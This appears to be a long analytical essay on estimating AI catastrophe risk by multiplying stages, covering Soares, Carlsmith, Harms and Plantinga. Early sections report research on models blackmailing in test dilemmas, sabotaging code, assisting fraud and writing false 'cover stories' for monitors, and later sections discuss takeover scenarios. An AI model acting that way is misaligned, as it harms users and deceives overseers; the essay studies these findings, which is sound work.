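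Training the model on about 10,000 dilemmas like those in the tests, using only answers in which it behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15%. Using answers in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of text reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then tried examples in which a user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. These also reduced the rate to about 1%, with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

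It also did better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, which the training on near-copies of the tests had not been designed to improve. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A forecaster who knew only that both models had passed the blackmail test would have given them the same chance of passing the next test.

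Two further results suggest that the advice worked by teaching the model something general. Another Claude model had revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Such gains lasted through later training that rewards a model for its behaviour.

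The researchers don't claim to have solved alignment. They don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they worked mostly on small and medium-sized models.

Fixes for alignment faults can carry over to somewhat larger models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse. But the agents treated one fault at a time, so the results provide little evidence about whether reducing deception also reduces flattery.

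Whether such fixes keep working on stronger systems matters a great deal. The forum writer who thought alignment staff already had a central role put the risk from the first AGI project at about 5%, but the risk from all projects over time at about 25%. On that view, most of the danger comes from methods that work at first and fail on later, stronger systems. A model 4.7 times larger is a modest step toward such systems.

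Other evidence is less encouraging. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published a year after researchers first reported the blackmail, describes four new kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has concluded that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov's results, since good methods can carry over even if most do not. But it means that one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed, unless one knows how the developers achieved it.

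All of these experiments also took place before any first critical try. Kutasov's team could train a model, watch it misbehave and try again with different examples, and they say that trying many variants was among the most important parts of the work. Developers will not have that chance on the first critical try. The tests may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes will reveal less about why it behaved well. The sources Mills interviewed said that the most advanced internal models sometimes write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

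The experiments make it less plausible that alignment consists of dozens of unrelated problems, each needing its own solution. They can't show whether a single remaining problem, such as a model that behaves well only while it is weak, would be enough to cause a disaster.

### Have pessimists changed their estimates?

The best-known pessimists have not become more hopeful in public. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book and Yudkowsky's 2026 essay are no more hopeful than Yudkowsky's 2022 list, and Carlsmith has moved towards their view.

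Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a more revealing case because he accepts much of the good news about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably trust what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what an average person would, though he thought it a close call. He was still very worried about future systems. In September 2026 he wrote that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

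This need not be stubbornness, since good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned model would pass the same tests. In the earlier example of safety tests, ten passes raised the chance of alignment only from 50% to 60%, but a single failure would cut it to 17%. So a pessimist can consistently give little weight to good results and take the break-ins of 2026 seriously. But the example assumes that failures are rare even among misaligned systems. A pessimist who expected them to be common should have given more weight to good behaviour.

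Soares did not assign probabilities to his conditions, so nobody can calculate what his estimate should be now. He did say that a rapid rise in humanity's competence about AGI could defeat his argument. The bills in Congress and OpenAI's three-week hesitation are small steps in that direction. A binding limit that the leading companies obeyed would be a much larger step, and several of the other conditions would probably become easier to meet too.

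## Are all the listed conditions really required?

If a binding worldwide limit stopped anyone from building AGI, it would no longer matter whether an organisation's bureaucracy could tell real alignment solutions from fake ones. Humanity could survive for as long as the limit held without meeting most of the conditions on Soares's list. Multiplying the chances of those conditions, even with each one properly conditioned on the earlier ones, gives only the chance that humanity meets all of them. The chance of survival can't exceed that figure if survival requires every condition, but it can if some conditions are unnecessary.

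### Upper and lower bounds

A required condition is one without which the outcome cannot happen. If every condition on a list is required, the outcome can be no more likely than all of them holding together:

P(outcome) ≤ P(all conditions hold)

Jointly sufficient conditions guarantee the outcome if they all hold, so the inequality points the other way:

P(outcome) ≥ P(all conditions hold)

For example, a traveller can't fly abroad unless she has a valid passport and the plane leaves. If the chance of both is 90%, her chance of flying is at most 90%, and it may be lower because she might oversleep. By contrast, she will get to the airport on time if the train runs and she catches it. If the chance of that is 80%, her chance of getting there on time is at least 80%, and it may be higher because she could take a taxi.

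| The conditions on the list are | The chance of the outcome is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All required, but perhaps not enough | At most the product | Soares's conditions for survival, as he intends them |
| Enough together, but perhaps not all required | At least the product | Carlsmith's premises for catastrophe |
| All required and enough together | Equal to the product | Silver's six stages, very nearly |
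| Neither | Above or below the product | Soares's conditions, if humanity can do without some of them |

The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes Carlsmith's six premises as conditions that must all be true for the catastrophe to occur. Carlsmith makes a weaker claim, which is why he calls his 5% a lower bound, but he doesn't think it leaves out much of the risk. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he says that almost any story of AI catastrophe involves trillions of dollars of damage and the loss of human power. The main exceptions he sees are that people might build dangerous systems without strong incentives, or might mishandle a problem that was easy to solve. He doubts that these account for close to half of the risk. If he is right, adding the missing routes to his 5% would bring it to 10% at most, well below the 77% that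 Soares gave for the three-premise version.

Soares says his list leaves things out, which would make the true chance of survival even lower than the chance of meeting every condition on it. But this holds only if every condition is required. A commenter under *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* thinks part of the real problem behind the fallacy is "treating stages as required when in fact they're optional".

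A pessimist can repair such a list by deleting any item that humanity might do without, or by wording that item more loosely. Soares does some of this himself, for instance by accepting either that one organisation has a long lead or that all of them are cautious. Adding an alternative makes it more plausible that the item is required, but also makes the item easier to meet, which raises the upper bound on the probability of survival.

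### Surviving with something missing

Soares invented an example in which survival needs 20 years of preparation, easy alignment and a competent research culture, and has a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith objected that the argument would depend mainly on the probability that humanity needs all three, "which pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%".

His objection can be put into the calculation. If meeting all three conditions guarantees survival, then:

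P(survival) = P(all) + P(survival | not all) × P(not all)

The example sets the second term to zero. If humanity instead has a 20% chance of surviving when at least one condition is missing, the result is 0.225 + 0.20 × 0.775, or 38%. If that chance is 5%, the result is about 26%, and if it is 36%, survival is slightly more likely than not. The 20% is only an illustration, but the result is sensitive to this number because there is a 77.5% chance that at least one condition is missing.

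The futures that lack at least one condition are not equally bad. If the three conditions are independent, there is a 45% chance that exactly one is missing, a 27.5% chance that two are, and a 5% chance that all three are. A reader who gives humanity a 30% chance with one missing, 7% with two and none with three also ends up with an overall chance of about 38%. The most likely future with only one condition missing has easy alignment and a competent research culture but less than 20 years to prepare. So the pessimist most needs to explain why too little time would be fatal even if the other two conditions were met.

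Carlsmith also had trouble saying what "the probability that you need all three" means, since someone who gives humanity a real chance without them already thinks they aren't all needed. He dislikes giving probabilities to his own probabilities, as in "I'm 50% sure that my probability should be above 80%". The formula avoids this difficulty by using the probability of survival if at least one condition is missing, which is an ordinary conditional probability. This is also clearer than being 80% sure that all three conditions are needed, which leaves open whether humanity would be certain to survive without them in the other 20% of cases or would merely have some chance. Those two readings give very different overall chances of survival.

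The longer the list, the more the total depends on the chance of surviving with some condition unmet. Fifteen conditions at 80% each have a 3.5% chance of all being met. If humanity has a 20% chance of surviving otherwise, its total chance of survival is about 23%, most of which comes from futures where at least one condition is unmet. To keep the total below 10%, the pessimist has to put the chance of surviving with something missing below about 7%. The pessimist can't get that figure from estimates of the individual conditions, and so has to argue separately that humanity would almost never survive with a condition unmet.

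### Trade-offs and ways around the problem

Soares conceded that a good enough technical solution might make up for failures elsewhere on his list. How much this raises the chance of survival depends on how often the solutions are that good. If his three groups of conditions, on the world, technical alignment and the organisations, each have an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three is 12.5%. Now suppose that in one-fifth of the futures where researchers solve alignment, the solution is so robust that the other two groups no longer matter. Humanity survives in all of those futures, which make up 10% of the total. In the other 40% of futures where researchers solve alignment, humanity still needs both of the other groups and survives a quarter of the time, which adds another 10%. The chance of survival rises from 12.5% to 20%, because a robust solution removes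 the need to meet two conditions that each had a 50% chance of failing.

The example is generous, because even an excellent solution does no good if the organisation that builds the first AGI ignores it. But a solution that obviously worked and took little extra effort would be much harder to ignore than one that needed years of extra work.

Soares's other concession is that ways of avoiding the alignment problem altogether set a floor on the chance of survival. He still puts the chance of ruin above 90%, because he is pessimistic about the ways he knows of. According to Rob Bensinger's summary of Soares's replies to Carlsmith, most of his hope comes from some surprise that he hasn't already thought of. Soares also said that he would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070. His estimate therefore depends on AGI probably coming fairly soon and on unforeseen ways of surviving amounting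 to less than 10%, and neither judgement is on the list. Both may be right, but an argument that many known things have to go right cannot support them, because they concern the unknown things.

Soares's list also barely accounts for a ban. It requires that the world be able to hold off deploying misaligned AGI until the research is finished, but otherwise it describes an organisation that builds AGI and uses it well. Harms says that the greatest hope of MIRI, where he and Soares both work, is now a global ban that slows AI progress long enough for alignment research to catch up. He describes MIRI's pessimism as conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Read that way, the list can bound only the chance of surviving AGI if somebody builds it. The chance that nobody builds it soon needs a separate estimate, which should come before the list.

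### When any one safeguard is enough

Optimists usually describe the same future the other way round, with catastrophe happening only if several safeguards all fail. Cappelen and colleagues call their version a "Swiss cheese" model, after a standard picture of accident prevention in which every layer of safety has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes in all the layers line up. Their layers are the four ways of surviving described earlier. Bentham's Bulldog's argument has the same structure, with five safeguards that it gives 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20% chances of working.

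The blogger points out that, on this description, a pessimist who is 90% confident that all five safeguards will fail has to give each one about a 98% chance of failing. If each had a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all five failed would be only 59%, and at 80% each it would be about one in three.

The two descriptions can both be true, because a safeguard may itself need several things to go right. If harmless goals are enough by themselves, humanity doesn't also need a ban or a good bureaucracy. But getting AI systems with harmless goals may take capable researchers, enough time and an organisation that listens to them, so much of Soares's list can be read as a description of what that one safeguard requires. Survival then takes only one working safeguard, but each safeguard may need several conditions to be met. Whether survival is likely depends on how many safeguards there are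 and how likely each one's conditions are to all be met.

A list of this kind can leave out safeguards. Dung describes a world where many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, hold each other back. Humanity survives even though nothing has stopped AI from becoming powerful, the systems' goals are not harmless, and people are not overseeing them in any ordinary sense. Dung compares this to why no human has ended humanity so far, which is that nobody is strong enough alone and large groups find it hard to cooperate on such a project. Cappelen and colleagues count such cases under oversight. Dung replies that the category doesn't matter if nobody had the scenario in mind when estimating the probability. Adding an "everything else" category makes the list logically complete but doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of.

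People can also overstate what a safeguard requires. Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that an AI whose goals conflict with ours need not destroy us. Nation states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and get into serious conflicts, but this alone doesn't give us much reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Power is useful for almost any goal, but a parent who needs some power to look after children need not always want more. To show that conflicting goals lead to catastrophe, someone would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best plan is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

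Svarc doesn't claim to know that AI systems will have moderate goals, and the comparison with a parent may be misleading for a system that can copy itself. But "the AI wants what we want" is a much stronger condition than "the AI doesn't want anything that would lead it to destroy us", and survival needs at most the weaker one. A pessimist who requires the stronger condition for survival will underestimate the chance of it.

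### Harms against the five safeguards

Bentham's Bulldog had a reasonable defence against the charge of all three errors, since each number assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms answers by examining the blogger's reasons for each number. The reasons for expecting better methods to succeed include developers' ability to direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour they want, and to train it in many environments. But by that stage, ordinary training of this kind has already failed. Another reason is that researchers might catch an AI scheming. Harms asks how noticing the problem would solve it. If the discovery frightens people into shutting the AI down, that belongs to the safeguard about near-disasters, and the blogger has counted it twice.

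He makes a similar point about the last safeguard, the 20% chance that AI couldn't defeat humanity. One of the blogger's reasons is that an AI might need to run experiments too conspicuous to hide. But by that stage the world has either seen no warning signs or failed to act on them, so conspicuous experiments would be less of an obstacle.

In the comments under Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, 1a3orn objected that Harms had read the blogger too narrowly. The blogger had written "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and Harms had attacked that technique. 1a3orn thought the blogger meant ordinary alignment methods in general, including newer ones that had largely replaced RLHF. Harms conceded that he should have checked, though another commenter thought the blogger used the term inconsistently.

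1a3orn's reading supports the blogger's first alignment estimate, because a wide range of methods is more likely to work than one old technique. But it weakens his second estimate, because if "ordinary methods" means everything that developers now use, their failure is much worse news and leaves fewer options for the "better methods". Harms suggests merging the two into a single safeguard. The blogger's two 70% estimates then amount to a 91% chance that researchers align AI in one way or another, and he might have been more reluctant to write that down than to write 70% twice.

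Harms also breaks the near-disaster safeguard into five steps. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together to stop it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He then quotes the blogger's own remark that five steps at 80% each give about a one-in-three chance, well short of the blogger's 60%.

This is a small conjunctive success argument, and the charge against Silver applies to it too. If an AI has done something so alarming that the whole world has united and defeated it, a lasting ban is surely much more likely than it looks now. An overall probability of 60% requires about 90% at each of the five steps, which doesn't seem absurd for the later ones. Harms makes a stronger point when he says that the AI has to be strong enough to count as superintelligent but weak enough for people to catch. He also doubts the blogger's historical precedent,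 that the Chernobyl disaster led people to shut down nuclear power, since many countries kept running and building reactors.

To put numbers on Harms's objections, suppose that better methods have a 30% chance of working after ordinary ones have failed, that a near-disaster leads to a shutdown one time in three, and that AI has a 95% chance of being able to defeat humanity. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.67 × 0.95, or about 12%. That is more than four times the blogger's figure, so errors like those Harms describes could matter a great deal.

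But it is still far from Harms's own view. Anyone who accepts the blogger's 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents and his 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them can't put this kind of catastrophe above 27%, even if every other safeguard is certain to fail. Better conditioning on later stages can't change that. Harms seems to recognise this, since he calls ordinary training their least tractable disagreement. He thinks the blogger is wrong to trust it for reasons unrelated to the number of stages, such as that training on human approval tends to produce flattery.

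Missing routes to disaster are a different problem. Dung claims that a list of safeguards gives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. This holds only if each safeguard is enough on its own, and alignment might not be. In Harms's scenario, a single rogue among well-behaved systems holds humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all life. The blogger gives other routes to disaster a separate 8%, conceding that disaster can happen even if the safeguards hold. Adding the 8% to his 2.6% gives roughly 11%, if the two don't overlap.

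Harms would rather use two stages. First, humanity might not build superintelligence, perhaps because something frightened people. Second, if it does, things might still turn out fine because alignment was easy, because it was hard but researchers managed it, or because AI never outcompeted us. With the blogger's numbers, the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence is 2.6% divided by 90%, or 2.9%. Harms thinks that anyone below 5% on that question is overconfident or uninformed. This is only his opinion, but with two stages the blogger has to state and defend a figure that his five stages leave implicit.

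### One project and a series of projects

Catastrophe can also be conjunctive for each AI project and disjunctive over all of them. The forum writer quoted earlier for the 5% and 25% estimates lists four things that have to happen for any one AGI project to cause a catastrophe directly:

- The AI pursues goals in a way that gives it reasons to take over if it is misaligned (35%).
- Its developers fail to align it (25%).
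- It gets access to resources in the real world (75%).
- It is powerful enough to take over (80%).

Each probability assumes the earlier items hold, and their product is 5.25%. The writer thinks much more pessimistic figures of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% are reasonable, but even these multiply to about 45%, so humanity would still be more likely than not to survive the first project. Unlike Soares's conditions, the four items are each close to necessary. For instance, an AI that never gets access to anything beyond its own computer can hardly take over the world, unless its ordinary outputs are enough to do the damage.

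Humanity, however, really does have to survive every project, because one catastrophe is enough, whatever happens in the others. In each project, at least one item on the list has to fail to happen. The writer puts the overall risk at about 25%, which is a judgement rather than a calculation.

If every project carried an independent 5.25% risk, the combined risk would pass 25% after six projects, and humanity would have about a 7% chance of getting through fifty. This calculation is Harms's year-by-year parody with projects in place of years, and the same objection applies, since developers should learn from each success. The writer does expect the risk to fall, because developers should get better at monitoring and should improve at alignment through practice and with help from aligned AI systems. Aligned systems might also help fight off misaligned ones.

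The total risk depends almost entirely on how fast the risk falls from one project to the next. Suppose the series never ends. If each project is a fifth less risky than the one before, the total is about 23%, close to the writer's estimate. If each is half as risky as the one before, the total is only 10%, and if each is a twentieth less risky, it is about 66%. A forecaster could agree with all four of the writer's numbers for the first project and still reach any of these totals.

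The risk need not fall smoothly either, because the writer expects some later projects to be run by people less careful than the specialist laboratories. Limiting how many organisations can build AGI would shorten the series of projects and remove some of the most dangerous ones.

In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares says that humanity needs a "pivotal action", a use of early AI that decisively prevents any other AI system from wiping out the planet. If the first successful project did that, humanity would not have to survive any later ones. This is why he demands so much of a single organisation, including a long lead, a strategy and the discipline to keep its secrets. People who expect the risk to fall quickly from one project to the next don't need any organisation to do all this, so for them several of his conditions are not required.

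## Is multiplying stages a fallacy at all?

The chain rule is a theorem, so a forecaster who gets a wrong answer from it must have put in a wrong probability or used a list of stages that doesn't match the outcome. Silver's probabilities for Trump's later stages were too low, and Soares's list may include conditions that humanity could do without. One reader of the dialogue about the 24 changes jokingly defined the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" as the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The same reader thought that Yudkowsky and Soares were pointing to something real, but that people on the forum too often remembered the name and forgot the actual mistakes.

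### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's post called Jeff Kaufman's cryonics estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman agreed that multiplying stages can mislead people, but denied that it had misled him. He had listed things that could go wrong and estimated the probability of each assuming that none of the earlier ones had happened. For example, the collapse of society could also put his cryonics organisation out of business, so his figure for the organisation failing covered only cases where society survives. He had explained this in a footnote, which he thought Yudkowsky might have missed.

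He had also looked for other routes. His list assumed that future technicians would scan a frozen brain and run it on a computer. They might instead revive the body, but he gave that less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect the tissue during freezing are toxic. Other suggestions, such as people in another universe making a copy of him, seemed even less likely.

He also did not accept that he was a motivated sceptic. He had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up for cryonics, and says he would have signed up if his estimate had exceeded it.

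He conceded that it is very hard to imagine having watched a string of surprising successes. He had tried to do so, for example by giving a low probability to the computer simulation being too expensive, since a world that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He also conceded that his first version was flawed because it contained several catch-all "other" items. Together they implied a 75% chance of failure for reasons he had not named, which cut the final probability to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. He later published a version without most of these items, but Yudkowsky still regarded it as a trick.

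Kaufman thinks the method is generally a good one because working through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long or difficult a project will be. Businesses similarly estimate what share of people will get through each step towards a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall share directly. Estimating purchases is easier than estimating whether cryonics will work, though. A shop can measure a conditional probability by counting how many of the people who put something in their basket go on to pay, but nobody has observed a frozen person reach the scanning stage.

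He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had given only two examples of the method failing, and asked for more cases, both successes and failures. This was fair, since two examples that a critic picked because they looked bad can show how the method fails but not how often.

### The trouble with the name

Several commenters under Yudkowsky's post objected to the word "fallacy". One said it leaves unclear whether the mistake is to break an event into stages at all, or to make one of the three errors while doing so. Yudkowsky pointed to a particular error in Silver's estimate, but he only asserted that Kaufman's contained the errors and left readers to find them, as if having many stages were enough to prove they were there.

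Another commenter replied that making an unsupported accusation and choosing a bad name are separate faults. The response was that the two are linked, because once people label a style of reasoning a fallacy, a critic can just point to an example of it. Someone else, who found Yudkowsky's criticism of Kaufman unhelpful, disagreed with Kaufman mainly over the "other" items and doubted that Yudkowsky even had this error in mind.

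Both sides of the AI debate can take the same shortcut. A pessimist can dismiss Carlsmith's report because it has six premises, and an optimist can dismiss Soares's post because it has about fifteen conditions. Either critic still has to find a probability that is wrong or an item that the outcome doesn't require. Harms did this when he went through Bentham's Bulldog's safeguards one at a time, which makes his criticism much stronger than an accusation of the fallacy alone.

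### Why careful people might still get it wrong

Yudkowsky advises against using the method at all. His best reason is that people rarely adjust their estimates enough, even when they try to condition on the earlier stages. If that is right, Kaufman's footnote shows only that he meant to condition his estimates. The commenter who defended Yudkowsky on this point thought Kaufman had probably made a mistake somewhere, but did not think it made his estimate terrible.

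Another commenter called the whole worry "dumb" because people are more often overconfident than underconfident. But a very low total probability is also a confident claim. Someone who gives each of ten steps an 80% chance may feel modest about every estimate, but after multiplying them would have to be 89% sure that the event won't happen.

This is a good reason to distrust the product, but not to stop thinking in stages. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance to an event that requires six things, without estimating each one, still implies an average of about 61% for each, given the earlier ones. Leaving those figures unwritten makes them harder to check. Yudkowsky himself wrote such figures down when he divided the markets' 74% for Trump between the last two stages.

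### How conjunctive an argument really is

Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks every argument has a "true conjunctiveness", the number of separate things it really depends on, and that a good breakdown into stages reflects this number without inflating it. His example of a conjunctive prediction is a lottery win followed by a lightning strike and a shark attack. A forecaster who didn't multiply the probabilities there would be badly wrong. Many serious predictions are similar, such as a very specific forecast of how some technology will develop over the next five years.

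So he rejects both "never use many stages" and "always prefer the disjunctive version" as rules. He thinks dividing an argument in the right places takes "discriminating taste", which includes making any common factor a premise of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster in August 2015 had given Trump a 15% chance of being a very effective campaigner, a 70% chance of the nomination if he was, and a 2% chance if he wasn't. Trump's overall chance of the nomination would then be 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.02, or about 12%. The forecaster needs only three estimates, and none requires imagining what Republican voters will be like after four surprising victories.

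Carlsmith thinks the case for AI catastrophe has at least two stages, since AI has to arrive and people have to die as a result, and that three is close to the minimum. Reasonable people can be unsure whether AI will arrive by 2070, whether alignment is hard and whether humanity will fail, for largely unrelated reasons. He therefore doesn't think that either his three-premise version or his six-premise version is artificially long.

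The weakness of this position is that people with good judgment can disagree. From the same three premises, Carlsmith arrived at 5% and Soares at 77%. It would help to have a check that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of where an argument naturally divides.

### A test by splitting

Soares said that Carlsmith's way of breaking down the question would push his estimates of survival too high "barring significant skill in extremizing conditional probabilities", which means moving them closer to 0% or 100%. A forecaster with this skill would move the later probabilities far enough to get the same answer even if the list were split into more stages, which suggests a way to test for the skill.

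Suppose a stage A happens exactly when two smaller things, A1 and A2, both happen. By the chain rule,

P(A) = P(A1) × P(A2|A1)

A forecaster can split any stage in two, estimate each part afresh, and check whether the product matches the original estimate.

One of Soares's conditions is that an organisation's bureaucracy can tell real alignment solutions from fake ones. Suppose a forecaster gives this 50%, then divides it into the staff recognising a fake and the managers listening to them. If the forecaster gives each of these 60%, the product is 36%, which conflicts with the original 50%. The forecaster then has to revise an estimate or the way the condition was divided.

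The forecaster may not have conditioned the second figure properly. To keep the total at 50%, the chance that managers listen, given that the staff can spot a fake, has to be about 83%. That may be reasonable, because an organisation with such good staff probably has managers who wanted them and respect their judgement. But the 50% might be the mistake instead, if dividing the stage reminded the forecaster of how often managers ignore experts. Or the staff may not be strictly required, since outside auditors could spot the fake. Then the full formula is

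P(A) = P(A1) × P(A|A1) + P(not A1) × P(A|not A1)

and the total is 50% if the auditors save the situation 35% of the time when the staff fail, because 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.50. The mismatch shows that the estimates conflict, and the forecaster has to think about organisations to decide which one to change.

An error of this size compounds when a forecaster repeats it. If the forecaster split each of six 50% stages in the same way, lowering each to 36%, the total would fall from 1.6% to about 0.2%, although the list would describe the same obstacles. Splitting can also raise the total. Someone who gives a stage 10% and then gives each of its two halves 40% ends up with 16% for that stage.

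Soares ran a test of this kind on himself, and his estimate of catastrophe fell by eight points when he went from three premises to six. Carlsmith's two versions agreed, but he had made them agree, and anyone can pass by working backwards from the answer they want. A better test is to estimate the pieces before the whole, or to ask someone else to estimate them. Even then, passing shows only that the numbers are consistent with one another. A forecaster who gives an overall chance of 50%, then splits it into stages of 60% and 83%, passes even if the true chance is 10%.

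Soares gave no probabilities for the conditions in his 2022 list, so the test can't be run on it directly. A reader can do a rough version by asking whether survival would have seemed just as unlikely if he had grouped the same obstacles under five headings. If not, the list is persuasive partly because it is long.

### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion had a dispute of the same form well before Yudkowsky's post. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000, in the section *Why Necessary?*), Alvin Plantinga asked whether ordinary historical evidence could show that the central Christian claims are true, including that Jesus was God in human form and that his death atoned for human sin. Plantinga is a Christian, but he thinks belief in these claims rests on the work of the Holy Spirit, not on historical argument. He laid out a six-step historical argument for them, loosely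 based on the work of the philosopher Richard Swinburne.

| Step | Plantinga's probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far, lowest values | Product so far, midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| God exists | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| God would reveal something to humanity | 90–100% | 81% | 85.5% |
| Jesus's teachings can reasonably be extended to the central claims | 70–90% | 56.7% | 68.4% |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 60–80% | 34.0% | 47.9% |
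| God raised him to endorse his teachings | 90% | 30.6% | 43.1% |
| The extension of those teachings is true | 70–90% | 21.4% | 34.5% |

He meant these numbers to be generous, but they still support a total of only 21% or about 35%. He called this effect the "principle of dwindling probabilities". He thought people who make such arguments tend to show that a step is likely, add it to what they know and then treat it as certain.

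That is a real mistake, and multiplying the probabilities prevents it. Plantinga illustrates it with a die, which will probably not land on one, probably not on two, and so on for every face. Someone who treated each of these as known would conclude that the die will land on no face. A story about AI in which each step is only likely can persuade people in the same way, if they accept each step and forget their doubt about it.

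### Other routes to the conclusion

Plantinga wrote that the probability of the conclusion is equal to or greater than the product of the stages' probabilities. He introduced the method with the example of a party. There is a 90% chance that Paul will be there, and a 90% chance that Eleonore will be if he is, so the chance that she is there is at least 81%. Adding Vonnie, at 80% if Eleonore comes, and Jim, at 95% if Vonnie does, gives at least 61.6% for Jim. This is a minimum because Jim might come even if some of the others don't.

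Suppose each guest has a 50% chance of coming when the person before them in the chain stays away. Eleonore's chance of coming is then 86%, Vonnie's about 76% and Jim's about 84%. The product of 61.6% is the chance that all four come, which is much lower than the chance that Jim comes.

*Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, which Swinburne drew from a 2004 paper, addresses this point. Swinburne complained that Plantinga had acknowledged the other routes but not pursued them. For example, God might have endorsed the teaching of the church without endorsing Jesus's own teachings, so the conclusion could be true even if two of the steps were false. Swinburne admitted that this was perhaps not very likely, but its probability still has to be added in. He also granted that some steps, such as the resurrection, are among the claims at issue, so every route must include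 them.

Both men therefore accepted that the product along one route is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. A lower bound of 35% is enough to support Plantinga's claim that this argument does not show Christianity to be probable. It cannot support his further claim that, on historical evidence alone, agnosticism would be the only sensible course. That claim needs an upper bound, which he could have found only by estimating the other routes too. Similarly, a pessimist about AI alignment who multiplies the chances of conditions that humanity could partly do without gets only a lower bound on the chance of success.

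### Which evidence each step uses

Swinburne's other replies concern the size of the numbers. If someone has checked 90 of 100 widgets and found them all red, Swinburne thinks 90% is a reasonable estimate that all 100 are red. That requires the probability of each remaining widget being red, given that all the earlier ones are, to average about 99%. A standard formula also gives about 90% (91/101), if every possible number of red widgets was equally likely at the start. Someone who thought 90% was confident enough for each of the ten remaining widgets would get a 35% chance that all 100 are red.

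William Lane Craig, a philosopher who defends the historical argument, makes a similar point about Cygnus X-1, an object that most astronomers think is a black hole. That conclusion depends on the laws of nature being the same there as here, general relativity, the object's mass and size, and further assumptions. Six such assumptions at 90% each would give only 53%. Craig takes this to show that something must be wrong with Plantinga's reasoning. More exactly, it shows that 90% is the wrong figure for the steps once astronomers have all their observations.

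The philosopher Timothy McGrew located the error more precisely in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004), a review of Plantinga's book. As Craig explains the criticism, Plantinga kept the evidence fixed while adding to the hypothesis, which can never make the hypothesis more probable. But someone arguing for the resurrection brings in new evidence at that step, such as the testimony of witnesses, which was not part of the case for God's existence. Judged on all the evidence, the expanded hypothesis can be more probable than the original hypothesis was before the new evidence.

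Suppose the existence of God starts with a probability of 50% and the full set of Christian claims with 10%. If the historical evidence is 100 times as likely when the full set is true as when it isn't, the probability of the full set rises to about 92%. The full set includes the existence of God, so the probability that God exists must rise to at least that level. The initial 50% therefore doesn't limit how probable the full set can become.

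Plantinga had already restated his view in *Rationality and public evidence* (2001), a reply to Swinburne, and he answered McGrew in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006). According to Craig, Plantinga agreed with McGrew's analysis but insisted that he had been objecting only to how Swinburne originally formulated the argument. Swinburne said he had always been adding evidence as he went along, though he admitted he had not made this clear in terms of probability. Timothy McGrew and the philosopher Lydia McGrew responded to Plantinga in *On the historical argument* (2006), published in the same journal issue as his reply.

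The agreement about structure did not settle the original question, which now depended on how strong the evidence was. Thomas Crisp tried to revive a version of Plantinga's argument in 2009. According to Lydia McGrew's *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018), he saw no principled reason to think that the evidence favoured the Christian claims by anything like the 100 to 1 that Swinburne's figures implied, rather than by 5 to 1 or 2 to 1. In the example above, 5 to 1 would give 36% and 2 to 1 would give 18%, instead of 92%.

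She replied that one can often judge such a ratio as a whole without knowing its parts. If she had never heard of Croatia and received an e-mail from a man there who wanted to discuss philosophy, she would have no idea how likely Croatians were to write to her. She could still sensibly conclude that he existed, and therefore that at least one Croatian did. Her point about e-mails is convincing, but whether the testimony of ancient witnesses is as hard to explain away is a historical question that a rule about multiplying can't settle.

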